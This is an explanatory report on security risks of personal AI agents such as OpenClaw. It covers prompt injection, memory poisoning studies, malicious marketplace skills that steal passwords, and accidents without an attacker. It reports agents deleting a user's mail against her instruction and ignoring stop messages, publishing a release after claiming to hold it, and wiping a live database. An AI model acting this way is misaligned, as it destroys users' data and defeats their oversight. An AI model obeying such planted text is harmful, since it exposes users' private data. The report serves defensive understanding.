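Whether the reply is sent depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that can only read mail cannot send it. If sending requires approval, the user sees a one-word draft to a gardening company and will probably reject it. If the agent can send without approval, the reply goes out from her address, and the mail service accepts it because the agent presented a valid token. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions its owner has authorised. An agent that uses its user's rights for a stranger's purpose in this way is called a confused deputy.

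The model would make the same mistake if the request were for her last three invoices instead of "tulip". The consequences would depend on which files the agent could open and where it could send them.

### Three properties that are dangerous together

Hostile text can lead to stolen data when an agent has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and a mail tool can provide all three parts by itself.

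The third property is the hardest to remove. An agent without permission to send email can still leak data through a web request, because the address it requests can contain the stolen text. Loading an image or showing the user a link that she then clicks may be enough.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers have demonstrated such attacks, including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack. The vendors fixed most of these vulnerabilities promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. That works when one company controls all the tools, but a user who combines a mail tool from one developer with a web tool from another may create a new route that neither developer knows about.

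Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must provide another reliable check. The rule covers more than the trifecta because its third property includes changes that don't send data out. For example, an attacker who gets an agent to delete a mailbox does damage without stealing any data.

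Meta applies the rule to an imaginary Email-Bot that reads, remembers and answers a user's mail. Its developer could let the bot read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from sensitive data, restrict its replies to trusted recipients, or require a person to check each draft.

The table applies both ideas to four ordinary tasks, assuming that the agent has only the tools each task requires.

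| Task | Reads strangers' text | Uses private data | Changes or sends something | Avoids the trifecta | Fits the Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare prices on public websites, without saved logins | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise new mail for the user alone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sort new mail into folders | Yes | Yes | Changes the mailbox but sends nothing out | Yes | Only with approval or another reliable check |
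| Answer a new customer using past correspondence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only with approval or another reliable check |

A personal agent can therefore do useful work within either limit only if it gives up some tools for each task. An OpenClaw agent with mail, files and a shell usually keeps all of them, so it has all three properties even when it is only summarising. It would also need the user's approval to answer customers, which she may find tiresome, or to work overnight, when she is asleep. Meta acknowledges that some popular uses will not fit the rule easily, such as background processes in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

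Meta allows an agent to change its combination of properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It could also start a new session with a fresh context. The second option is less safe on OpenClaw because the agent loads its memory files into each session, and these may contain something a stranger wrote.

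### Instructions that wait in memory

Suppose the newsletter instead tells assistants to remember that the user likes to end her emails with "tulip". The agent saves this as a preference and sends nothing. A week later she asks it to write to her bank, and the email ends with "tulip". By then she may have deleted the newsletter, and her own request looks like the cause.

In memory poisoning, an attacker places false or harmful material in what an agent stores. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) describes persistent memory as a fourth capability that makes the "lethal trifecta" more dangerous. The other three are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. With persistent memory, a hostile instruction can arrive before the agent has the tools to carry it out, and take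 effect once the user connects them. An attacker can also split an instruction across several messages that each look harmless.

Both the delay and the fragments make detection harder. A filter that checks each message separately may find nothing wrong. An approval prompt may not help, because the later action looks like what the user just requested. If the stored note gives a false address for her accountant, she may approve sending the tax papers without noticing the address.

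In January, Palo Alto Networks wrote that OpenClaw stored web pages, user commands and the output of skills without recording how much to trust each one. OpenClaw later added a filter on what moves from daily notes into long-term memory. The filter may stop some poisoned notes, but the agent can also edit its memory files directly.

### Poisoning a live OpenClaw agent

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, April 2026) tested what happens once an attacker has changed an agent's stored files. The agent was OpenClaw, running on a Mac mini and connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and local files. The researchers controlled all the accounts, and Stripe ran in test mode, so no real money moved.

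The researchers distinguished three kinds of stored state. "Knowledge" is what the agent remembers, mainly in MEMORY.md. "Identity" covers the files that describe the agent, its owner and its rules. "Capability" means its skills, including any programs they contain.

The study defined 12 harmful outcomes. Six were leaks of private information, including login keys, a passport scan and medical notes. The other six were actions that are hard to undo, such as issuing refunds, ending a contract by email or deleting the agent's own working folder.

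Each attack had two phases. The researchers first altered the agent's state, either by sending a message that led it to change a file or by installing a skill. They then sent an ordinary-looking request that relied on the change, usually in a new session. In one example, the agent recorded a false habit of issuing refunds. After a later request for "the usual refund pass", it refunded customers without asking.

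The researchers tested each model on 88 cases, 12 without poison and 76 with it, and ran the full set five times. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation. A refusal, a question or any other delay counted as a successful defence.

| What was poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
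| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model, but poisoning still at least tripled its attack success rate. The researchers conclude that the weakness lies in the agent's structure rather than in a particular model.

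The detailed results suggest that agents are more likely to act on false information when it is stored in memory. Half of the Knowledge cases planted the false context in MEMORY.md, and the other half planted it earlier in the same conversation. Opus 4.6 acted on it 40% of the time when it came from the conversation and 80% when it came from memory. The other three models also acted on it more often when it came from memory, though for GPT-5.4 the difference was tiny.

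Opus 4.6 followed hostile text in a skill's description in only 3.3% of cases, but hostile programs inside skills succeeded every time. The computer can run such a program without the model reading it first, so a model that is good at rejecting suspicious text may never see the hostile code.

The researchers also tested defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest attack success rates. The best was a safety checklist that the agent consulted before important actions. It reduced the attack success rate to 17.5% for Knowledge and 9.2% for Identity, but only to 63.8% for Capability. When the checklist was installed but not loaded at the start of a session, the agent rarely benefited from it, and all three rates stayed above 70%.

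Another defence instructed all four models to show the owner any lasting change to their memory or identity files and wait for approval. The average success rate for planting bad updates fell from 87% to 5%. The rate of legitimate updates also fell, from 100% to about 6%, which the researchers interpret as a conflict between safety and an agent's ability to learn. The conflict may be milder than these figures suggest, because many of the missing updates may have been waiting for approval that an owner would have given. The owner would then have to answer frequent questions and recognise the bad updates.

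The high success rates apply to an attacker who can already plant the poison. The researchers planted it through the agent's own chat channel or by installing a skill, not through a hostile email. A stranger would first have to get the model to follow instructions in an email, which would often fail. However, the researchers tested each kind of poison separately, and a combination might work better.

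### What agents do when someone asks directly

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) compared OpenClaw with AutoClaw, QClaw, KimiClaw, MaxClaw and ArkClaw, five products that Chinese technology companies based on it. The test had 205 cases in 13 categories, from gathering information about a network to stealing data and destroying files.

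Most cases gave the agent a risky instruction directly instead of hiding it in other material, and counted as a success if the agent carried it out. The overall success rate ranged from 16% for MaxClaw to 55% for QClaw, with OpenClaw at 19%. These figures measure how often agents obey risky requests more than how well they resist prompt injection.

Some of those requests could also be legitimate. An owner with a broken internet connection might ask the agent to list the computer's network addresses, but listing them counted as a successful attack. Gathering this kind of information accounted for 26 of the 40 successful attacks on OpenClaw when it ran on GPT-5.4 mini. In the 162 cases that did not involve gathering such information, the agent carried out 14 instructions, or about 9%. Some of its failures were serious, however, and in one case it displayed a private login key in full.

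The comparison also shows that the software around a model affects how many of the instructions an agent carries out. With the same model, Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw carried out 50 of the 205 instructions and KimiClaw carried out 84. Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to KimiClaw's more extensive use of tools and looser controls. The products differ in several ways, so the test cannot show which difference was responsible.

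### How far better models help

Newer models resist hostile text much better than those in the April studies. Some of the best evidence comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, describes a benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 broadly applicable attacks on agents that write code, use tools or control a screen. Anthropic built it with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes.

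*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports the results for Claude Opus 5 that Anthropic published in July 2026. A single prompt injection attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against its predecessor Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of model can therefore change the risk about tenfold.

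OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for text the model will wrongly follow. In OpenAI's internal test of hostile text from outside sources, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenth of the earlier rate. But OpenAI used GPT-Red for both the training and the test, and a different attacker might find weaknesses that it missed.

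Attacks are much more likely to succeed when they can be repeated. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, the rate was 4.8% after 100 attempts, according to system card results cited in hugobowne's *Prompt Injection Robustness*. The improvement is large enough to take seriously, even though the two tests may not be identical.

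An agent's vulnerability also depends on its environment. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts to hijack it with hostile text in a restricted coding environment. When the same model controlled a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards reduced the 78.6% rate only to 57.1%. The coding result alone would have misled an owner about how safe a browsing agent was.

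Fewer results are available for adaptive attackers, who change their approach after each failure. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes an internal adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. Its attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time when improved safeguards were added. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on its browser agent in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If these were a random sample of possible scenarios, attacks could still succeed in nearly 3% of all scenarios.

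Tests from outside the big developers are less reassuring, though they cover older models. The LivePI benchmark tests agents against hostile text in outside content. Wizwand's leaderboard *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists attack success rates from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the group-chat test, attacks succeeded against all five models every time, according to Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*. Fifteen cases are too few for a precise rate, but they suggest that an agent with a low average rate can still be badly protected in one channel. OpenClaw users often connect their agents to group chats.

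### Can training solve the problem?

Anthropic aims for agents that can handle valuable tasks "without significant prompt injection risk". When it released Opus 4.5, it said the problem was far from solved, but results since then support its optimism. Developers can generate new attacks automatically, train the next model to resist them and repeat the process. Anthropic has also made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several plans, which reduces approval prompts. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison takes this as a sign of Anthropic's confidence.

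Others argue that training makes attacks less likely to succeed but cannot prevent them entirely, because models still receive instructions and data in one stream. Meta calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" of all language models. According to SuperAlign, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that it may never be fully solved within the model itself. The Decoder reports that OpenAI made a similar admission in December. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a post about Meta's rule on the security blog mbgsec, complained that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still believed prompt injection could be fixed.

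The two sides are partly addressing different questions, one about the risk to a single person and the other about the risk across many agents. Training can make a successful attack on any one person rare, but it does less to discourage an attacker who can send the same email to thousands of agents. At a success rate of 0.2%, 10,000 hostile emails would take control of about 20 agents. Willison wrote in 2025 that stopping 95% of attacks was "very much a failing grade" in web security. The best models now stop a far larger share, but an attacker who needs only one success can keep trying.

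These gains also benefit only people who use the best models. OpenClaw users choose which model to run, and some run a small one at home to save money or keep their mail private. None of the system-card figures covers such a setup.

False information from an outsider could still mislead a model that never followed outsiders' instructions. For example, an attacker might email the agent that the user's accountant has a new email address, which gives the model no instruction to reject. If the agent stores the address and the user later asks it to send her tax papers to the accountant, it will send them to the attacker at her request. To prevent this, someone has to check the address with the accountant, or the agent must lack permission to send files to new recipients.

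## Third-party skills that run with the agent's permissions

Users install skills themselves, so an attacker who publishes a malicious one doesn't need to send a hostile email. Researchers found hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, within about three months of the agent's first release.

### From publication to use

A skill's folder needs only one file, SKILL.md, which holds the instructions and a description that helps the agent decide when to use them. Wang and colleagues' survey of OpenClaw's security lists scripts and templates among the supporting material, but more than half of the ClawHub skills that Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues collected for *Context Matters* (2026) contained no script.

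| Step | What happens | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing | The author uploads the folder using a GitHub account | Automated scanners, since February 2026 |
| Finding | The user, or sometimes the agent, picks a skill by its name, description or popularity | The user |
| Installing | The user copies the folder to a place where the agent looks for skills | The user, if she reads the files |
| Loading | The model sees the description and loads the full instructions if they seem useful | Nobody except the model |
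| Running | The agent follows the instructions and runs any scripts | The user, but only if she has turned approval prompts on |

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) reports that in early 2026, publishing on ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. Other marketplaces require even less. Skills.sh, for example, has no publisher login and automatically lists a skill once someone installs it from GitHub with the site's tool.

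Accounts differ on whether ClawHub's scanners finish before users can download a skill. OpenClaw's February announcement described a scan that runs after publication. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study by the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, describes a check before a skill enters the catalogue. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that ClawHub's documentation describes no mandatory review before publication.

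### How a skill differs from an ordinary app

A skill works through the agent and uses whatever permissions the agent already has. A phone app, by contrast, must request permission to read the user's contacts, and the phone can deny it.

The skill format has a field where a skill's author can name the tools it uses. The field resembles a list of permissions, but Pandey and colleagues point out that it grants access instead of limiting it. In Anthropic's Claude Code, naming a tool removes the approval prompt for that tool and leaves every other tool available. The field also cannot specify access to passwords or keys.

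Few skill authors list the tools their skills use. Pandey and colleagues could read the relevant part of 6,061 skills, and only 770 of them listed any tools. Of those lists, 59% understated what the skill could do and 39% included tools it did not appear to need; some did both. A user who relied on the list would often be misled, and if it included unneeded tools, she might not see some approval prompts.

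A skill's instructions are also harder to check than an app's code because they are in plain language. *MalSkills* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that appears to help with server problems. The instructions in its SKILL.md are to prepare a diagnostic report, a settings file adds the user's cloud login keys to the report, and a script uploads everything. Each file looks reasonable by itself, so a reviewer has to read all three together to see the theft.

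### Koi Security's count

The best-known count of malicious skills comes from Koi Security (2026), which sells tools for monitoring the software employees install. It examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub around the end of January and classified 341 as malicious. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and the researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding.

Koi attributed 335 of the 341 skills to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube summarisers or connections to Google Workspace. Their documentation listed a program that users had to install first. On Windows, this program recorded keystrokes and came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software cannot look inside. On a Mac, users had to paste in a command that downloaded Atomic Stealer, which takes saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and documents. Criminals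 rent Atomic Stealer for $500 to $1,000 a month.

ClawHavoc was therefore mostly a familiar attack in a new setting. The malware worked once someone ran the installer, whether or not the agent had broad permissions. Some of the other six skills depended more on the agent. One posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's file of stored keys to an outside address. Two others worked as advertised but opened a connection that let the attacker run commands.

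The common claim that 12% of ClawHub's skills were malicious is correct for that date (341 of 2,857, or 11.9%). But this is a share of listings, not of installations or authors, and it mainly reflects one campaign, ClawHavoc, which uploaded many near-identical copies. Without those copies, the share would have been about 0.2%. By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the share had fallen to about 7.7%.

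Koi gave no installation counts, so the number of victims is unknown. Download figures would not be a reliable guide either, because *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the attackers inflated both downloads and ratings. The paper also cites the security group Antiy CERT, which had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts by February 5, 677 of them to one account. That is more than Koi had found 11 days later, so the two groups must have counted differently.

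Two other early figures also need care. Unit 42 cites Bitdefender's finding that about 17% of skills carried malicious payloads, but this refers to the skills Bitdefender analysed in the first few weeks. The security company Snyk announced 1,467 "malicious payloads" among 3,984 skills. Holzbauer and colleagues report that 36.82% of those skills had some security flaw, even a minor one such as a carelessly stored key. That is 1,467 skills, so Snyk's headline number appears to include many that were careless rather than malicious. In their technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), Snyk's researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand but did not have time to review every skill their tools had flagged.

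### Studies across marketplaces

Later studies examined many more skills. The table gives their main results, including those from *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Skills examined | Method | Result | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com (January) | Pattern search, test runs, then two human reviewers | 157 malicious (0.16%) | 0.4% of positive results, by the study's own estimate |
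| Wang, Wang and colleagues | 150,108 from seven marketplaces | Program analysis with a language model, then human review | 400 malicious (0.27%) | 220 of the 620 flagged skills not confirmed |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 238,180 from three marketplaces and GitHub (March) | Scanners, then comparison of a sample with the surrounding project | 15 of 2,887 flagged cases still suspicious | Most alarms probably false |
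| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 from ClawHub (May 31) | Three scanners and a language model | 206 malicious (0.3%), 25,504 suspicious (37.8%) | Not measured |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 from skillsmp and ClawHub (July and August) | Language model reads the files, then a test run | 338 malicious or suspicious (5.4%) | Not measured |

Studies in which people confirmed the results found that well under 1% of skills were malicious, but in March the automated scanners on ClawHub and Skills.sh flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of the skills they checked. Scanners also disagree about which skills are dangerous. When Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills, at least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33.

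The low figures have weaknesses too. Liu and colleagues ran each suspicious skill for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container with fake passwords and watched whether it sent them anywhere. When they reviewed 413 candidates that the test had not confirmed, 1.9% were attacks the test had missed, and 93.2% contained triggers that had never activated. They did not count the skills with inactive triggers as malicious. If many of them were, the true rate could be several times higher than 0.16%.

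Holzbauer and colleagues' 0.52% is a share of flagged skills, not of all skills. They checked whether each flagged skill made sense alongside the rest of its GitHub project, but a careful attacker could make a malicious skill fit. Two reviewers checked 18 of the projects by hand and found all of them harmless, but a sample that small could miss a substantial minority of bad ones. This part of the study left out ClawHub because its skills have no GitHub project to compare with.

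The share of skills that are malicious also depends heavily on a few attackers. One attacker was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills in Liu and colleagues' study. A marketplace's share can therefore jump in a day if one person uploads hundreds of copies of a malicious skill, and fall just as quickly when the marketplace removes them.

### Malicious skills and careless ones

A legitimate mail skill and one that steals mail both need to read the mailbox and connect to the internet. Pandey and colleagues therefore scored each skill author's apparent intent separately from how much the skill could do. Half the skills in their sample could apparently run commands, and 13% could access passwords or keys. Among skills in the two highest categories for potential damage, 315 showed signs of malice and 1,306 did not. Pandey and most of the team work for the company that makes the scanner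 they used, and no outsider has tested it. The team did, though, read 140 apparently harmless skills in full and found no missed attacks.

Koc and colleagues' data include one careless example, a controller for Roku television devices published by a known OpenClaw maintainer. The skill works as promised, but it also accepts commands through Telegram without clear access control and doesn't properly disclose this. ClawHub labelled it suspicious. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), which examined software-engineering skills, also found that many on ClawHub lacked clear limits on their instructions or reasonable permission requirements.

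A careless skill gives the agent no new permissions, but it can lead the agent to use existing ones when the user does not expect it, or give someone else a way in. Many skills also download other software when they run. Of the 2,871 skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample that relied on such software, 99% did not specify an exact version for at least one component. A harmless skill could therefore become dangerous when someone else updates a component it uses.

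### ClawHub's controls

In February, ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that combines dozens of antivirus tools (The Hacker News, 2026). According to OpenClaw's announcement, *OpenClaw Partners with VirusTotal for Skill Security*, a language model also summarises what each skill's code does. ClawHub automatically approves skills rated benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily. OpenClaw cautions in the announcement that a skill that tells an agent in ordinary language to do harm "won't trigger a virus signature".

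By the end of May, ClawHub had added SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that examines a skill's instructions and stated abilities, and a scan for dangerous code patterns. A language model uses all the scan results to give the final verdict. Koc and colleagues found that the tools detect different problems. VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% of the skills judged malicious, while SkillSpector had flagged only 6.8% of them but 75.3% of those judged suspicious. The verdicts were based partly on the scanners' results, so these percentages are not independent success rates.

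Checks on publishers have changed less. ClawHub requires a GitHub login, but as of April no marketplace tied a skill to a verified identity, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*. The 12 accounts that Antiy CERT identified looked like other newcomers' accounts. Digital signatures, which could show who published a skill and whether anyone had altered it, were still a proposal on ClawHub in May.

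Liu and colleagues reported all 157 malicious skills they found, and the two marketplaces removed every one. But removing a listing does not delete the copies that users have already installed. Koi offers a skill that checks for these copies, but Koi also found malware posing as security scanners, so users have to choose such tools carefully.

No published study measures how much ClawHub's controls have helped. The share of malicious skills fell from 11.9% in Koi's first audit to 0.3% in May, but the two counts used different methods, and ClawHub grew about 24-fold between them. If it had kept all 341 original malicious skills and added only harmless ones, the share would still have fallen to 0.5%.

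If more than a third of skills carry a "suspicious" label and very few are malicious, users have good reason to ignore the label. Making the scanners less sensitive would reduce the number of warnings, but *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested existing scanners on 9,740 skills and found that those with fewer false alarms missed many more of the malicious ones.

### Comparison with browser extensions and software packages

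Browser extensions and the code packages that programmers download from registries such as npm and PyPI have had many of the same problems. Attackers publish under names that resemble popular ones, and Koi found 29 skills with names similar to that of ClawHub's installation tool.

Abandoned project addresses are another familiar weakness. If a developer changes their GitHub username, someone else may be able to register the old one and publish at the old address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory that pointed to seven such addresses, and users had downloaded one of these skills 2,032 times. The researchers registered the old usernames so that attackers could not. ClawHub is less exposed because it stores its own copies of skills.

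Established defences against these problems, including pinned versions, stronger publisher logins and a ban on reusing old names, should therefore work for skills too. Permission lists are less effective for skills. A browser blocks an extension from using permissions it did not request, so extension developers tend to request too many. Nothing similar restricts a skill, so its author can leave the list empty without losing any access. Packages are closer to skills in this respect, since their code can also run with the user's full rights.

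Package scanners also check mainly code, whereas 84.2% of the flaws that Liu and colleagues catalogued in malicious skills were in SKILL.md. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a test collection that includes 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, describes most of them as existing supply-chain attacks adapted to skills. But a skill runs while the agent is doing something the user requested, so it can present password theft as a normal login step. Some skills also target the agent itself. One in the collection was set up to run again in every agent session, and others included a script that rewrote the agent's instructions.

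## Harm without an attacker

An agent with broad permissions can do serious damage while carrying out its owner's request. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) note that much of the research on data leaks concerns attackers, although agents can also expose or change sensitive data in routine use.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it to take no action until she said so. Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that the same arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In her real inbox, the agent started deleting mail without asking.

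According to Yue, whose explanation Willison (2026) reproduces, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session gets close to that limit, the agent's software compacts the session by replacing its older parts with a summary. Yue wrote that her original instruction was lost in this step. If she is right, the agent still had the task of cleaning up the inbox but no longer had the instruction to wait.

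Her diagnosis is plausible, but confirming it would require the session's logs. Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* describes screenshots in which the agent says it broke her instruction and apologises. These messages do not establish the cause, because a model can produce a convincing explanation of its behaviour that does not match the actual cause.

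Goldman writes that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. One command in Yue's screenshot was to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on a keep list, which fits the OECD's account better. Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover some of it.

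Yue's instruction was only text in the conversation. Unless she had turned on approval prompts, nothing outside the model enforced it.

### Why she could not stop it from her phone

According to the screenshot's timestamps, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, and finally wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes how she ran to the Mac mini and ended the agent's processes there.

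Yue was trying to stop the agent by sending it chat messages from her phone, but a chat message alone does not shut down a program. Her messages may have waited in a queue until the agent finished its current run, or the model may have received them and carried on. The screenshot fits both possibilities. Ending the process works in either case because the operating system stops the program without involving the model. Yue might also have been able to use her phone to revoke the agent's access through her Google account, but few people would think of that while their mail was disappearing.

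### An experiment with missing rules

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested the kind of failure Yue described. The team, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, gave agents legitimate tasks in a simulated environment and varied three conditions independently:

- Goal pressure: the task was urgent, for example because of a deadline.
- Degraded constraints: partway through, a summary replaced the conversation. It kept the goal and the progress so far but left out the rules on what the agent must not do.
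- Unsafe opportunity: the agent had a tool that could carry out the forbidden action. It could always finish safely without using it.

The main experiment covered six kinds of task, from sorting a mailbox to releasing software. Five models ran each task five times under each of the eight combinations of conditions, for a total of 1,200 runs. A run counted as a violation only if the forbidden action took effect. The table combines the runs with and without goal pressure, so each row covers 300 runs.

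| Rules still in the agent's context | Unsafe action available | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.33% |
| No | No | 0% |
| No | Yes | 55% |

Goal pressure mattered much less. When the rules were missing and the unsafe action was available, it raised the violation rate from 49.3% to 60.7%, though one of the five models did slightly better under pressure.

The two zeros follow from the design, since an agent cannot complete a forbidden action without the means to do it. When agents had the means, how often they took the forbidden action depended heavily on whether they could still see the rules.

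The published totals for each task imply that all 28 violations behind the 9.33% figure came from one of the six tasks. In that task, the agent had to recover a missing research file using only its own lab's resources, and report that it was blocked if it couldn't. Agents that could still see this rule went to an outside source in 28 of 50 runs.

The same totals imply that when the summary left out the rules and the unsafe action was available, agents deleted mail in 31 of 50 runs of the mailbox task. The task's original instruction, which closely resembled Yue's, was to change nothing, present a list and wait for confirmation.

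The software release task tested whether an agent would obey a stop instruction. Without the rules, agents published the release in 45 of 50 runs. In one case, the agent said it was holding the release back, then published it on the next turn, so owners can't rely on an agent's report that it has stopped.

Ying and colleagues then ran ten new tasks with all three risk conditions present and found violations in 62% of 250 runs. When they repeated the runs with the rules left in place, the rate fell to zero, even though the unsafe tool was still present. Compaction itself did not cause the violations. In four of these tasks, agents committed none when the summary preserved the rules, compared with a violation rate of 87% when the summary omitted them. That rate is probably higher than usual, because the researchers picked tasks in which violations were already common.

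The researchers removed the rules deliberately, so the study does not show how often real compaction loses them. It does suggest why permissions matter, since an owner can't easily control what a summary leaves out but can often decide whether the agent can delete mail. Read-only access would have been enough for the suggestions Yue asked for.

### Rebuilding reported incidents

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a system that uses AI agents to recreate publicly reported incidents offline with fake data. It produced 108 replications of 96 incidents, nearly all with a matched control that lacks only the feature reported as the cause.

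In one incident, in July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. In the replication, the project's automated tests use the live database, and running them wipes part of it. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. A careful programmer would run the tests in both versions, but doing so destroys real data only in the replication.

Across the replications, agents based on five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control sessions. This is good evidence that the hazards caused most of the harm in the simulations. It is weaker evidence about what caused the original incidents, because reports rarely name the model or include the conversation that preceded the mistake.

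Of the 72 incidents in the study's catalogue that harmed someone outside a test, 62 involved no attacker and two were prompt injection. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or folder (23 incidents), and taking a high-impact step without a check that a human process would have required (21). The Agent Incident Registry, a different catalogue, also records failures without an attacker. The study's figures probably understate the share of attacks, because people notice when their files disappear but may never learn that somebody copied them.

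### What the agents could see

Wang and colleagues used another model to examine the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions from two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, a tool's output had shown the hazard before the agent caused harm. The agent did not identify the hazard in its own text beforehand in any of the 164 sessions.

A replication based on Anthropic's Cowork agent shows how an agent can cause harm without an attacker. Apple's iCloud can keep a file's contents online and leave an empty placeholder on the computer. An agent reorganising a folder copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. The file list showed sizes of zero bytes, but the agent treated the copies as complete.

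In the other 100 sessions, no earlier output had shown the hazard, so reading the outputs more carefully would not have helped. A more cautious agent might still have looked for problems before acting.

The team also reran whole sessions, changing one element at a time. For each model, they used 7 to 11 replications in which it had repeatedly caused harm, so the ranges below are much higher than the overall rates.

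| Change | Sessions with harm, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| Note stating the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| Note stating the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% to 62% |
| User's rule repeated in the request | 67% to 80% |
| Safe method available but not mentioned in the request | 67% to 100% |
| Safe method named in the request | 17% to 60% |

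A warning that the tests would delete the live database worked far better than an equally long note about something else. It had the greatest effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which with it caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions. Wang and colleagues recommend giving such warnings at the moment the agent acts.

However, their evidence on the timing of warnings is mixed. They had the model choose again at the first harmful step in 208 sessions, after adding a warning to either the first tool output or the last one before that step. In 53 sessions, either warning alone cut the harm by at least half. Only the early warning did so in 19, and only the late one in 6. The warning's content therefore seems to matter more than its timing. The researchers also knew the danger when they wrote the warnings, while a real system would first have to detect it.

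GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 33 sessions of the inbox replication of the Yue case, but it deleted mail in 5 of 10 runs of Ying and colleagues' mailbox task when the summary omitted the rule. The samples are small and the simulated mailboxes differ, so Yue's explanation could still be correct, but compaction evidently does not always lead to deletion.

### The 43.4% claim

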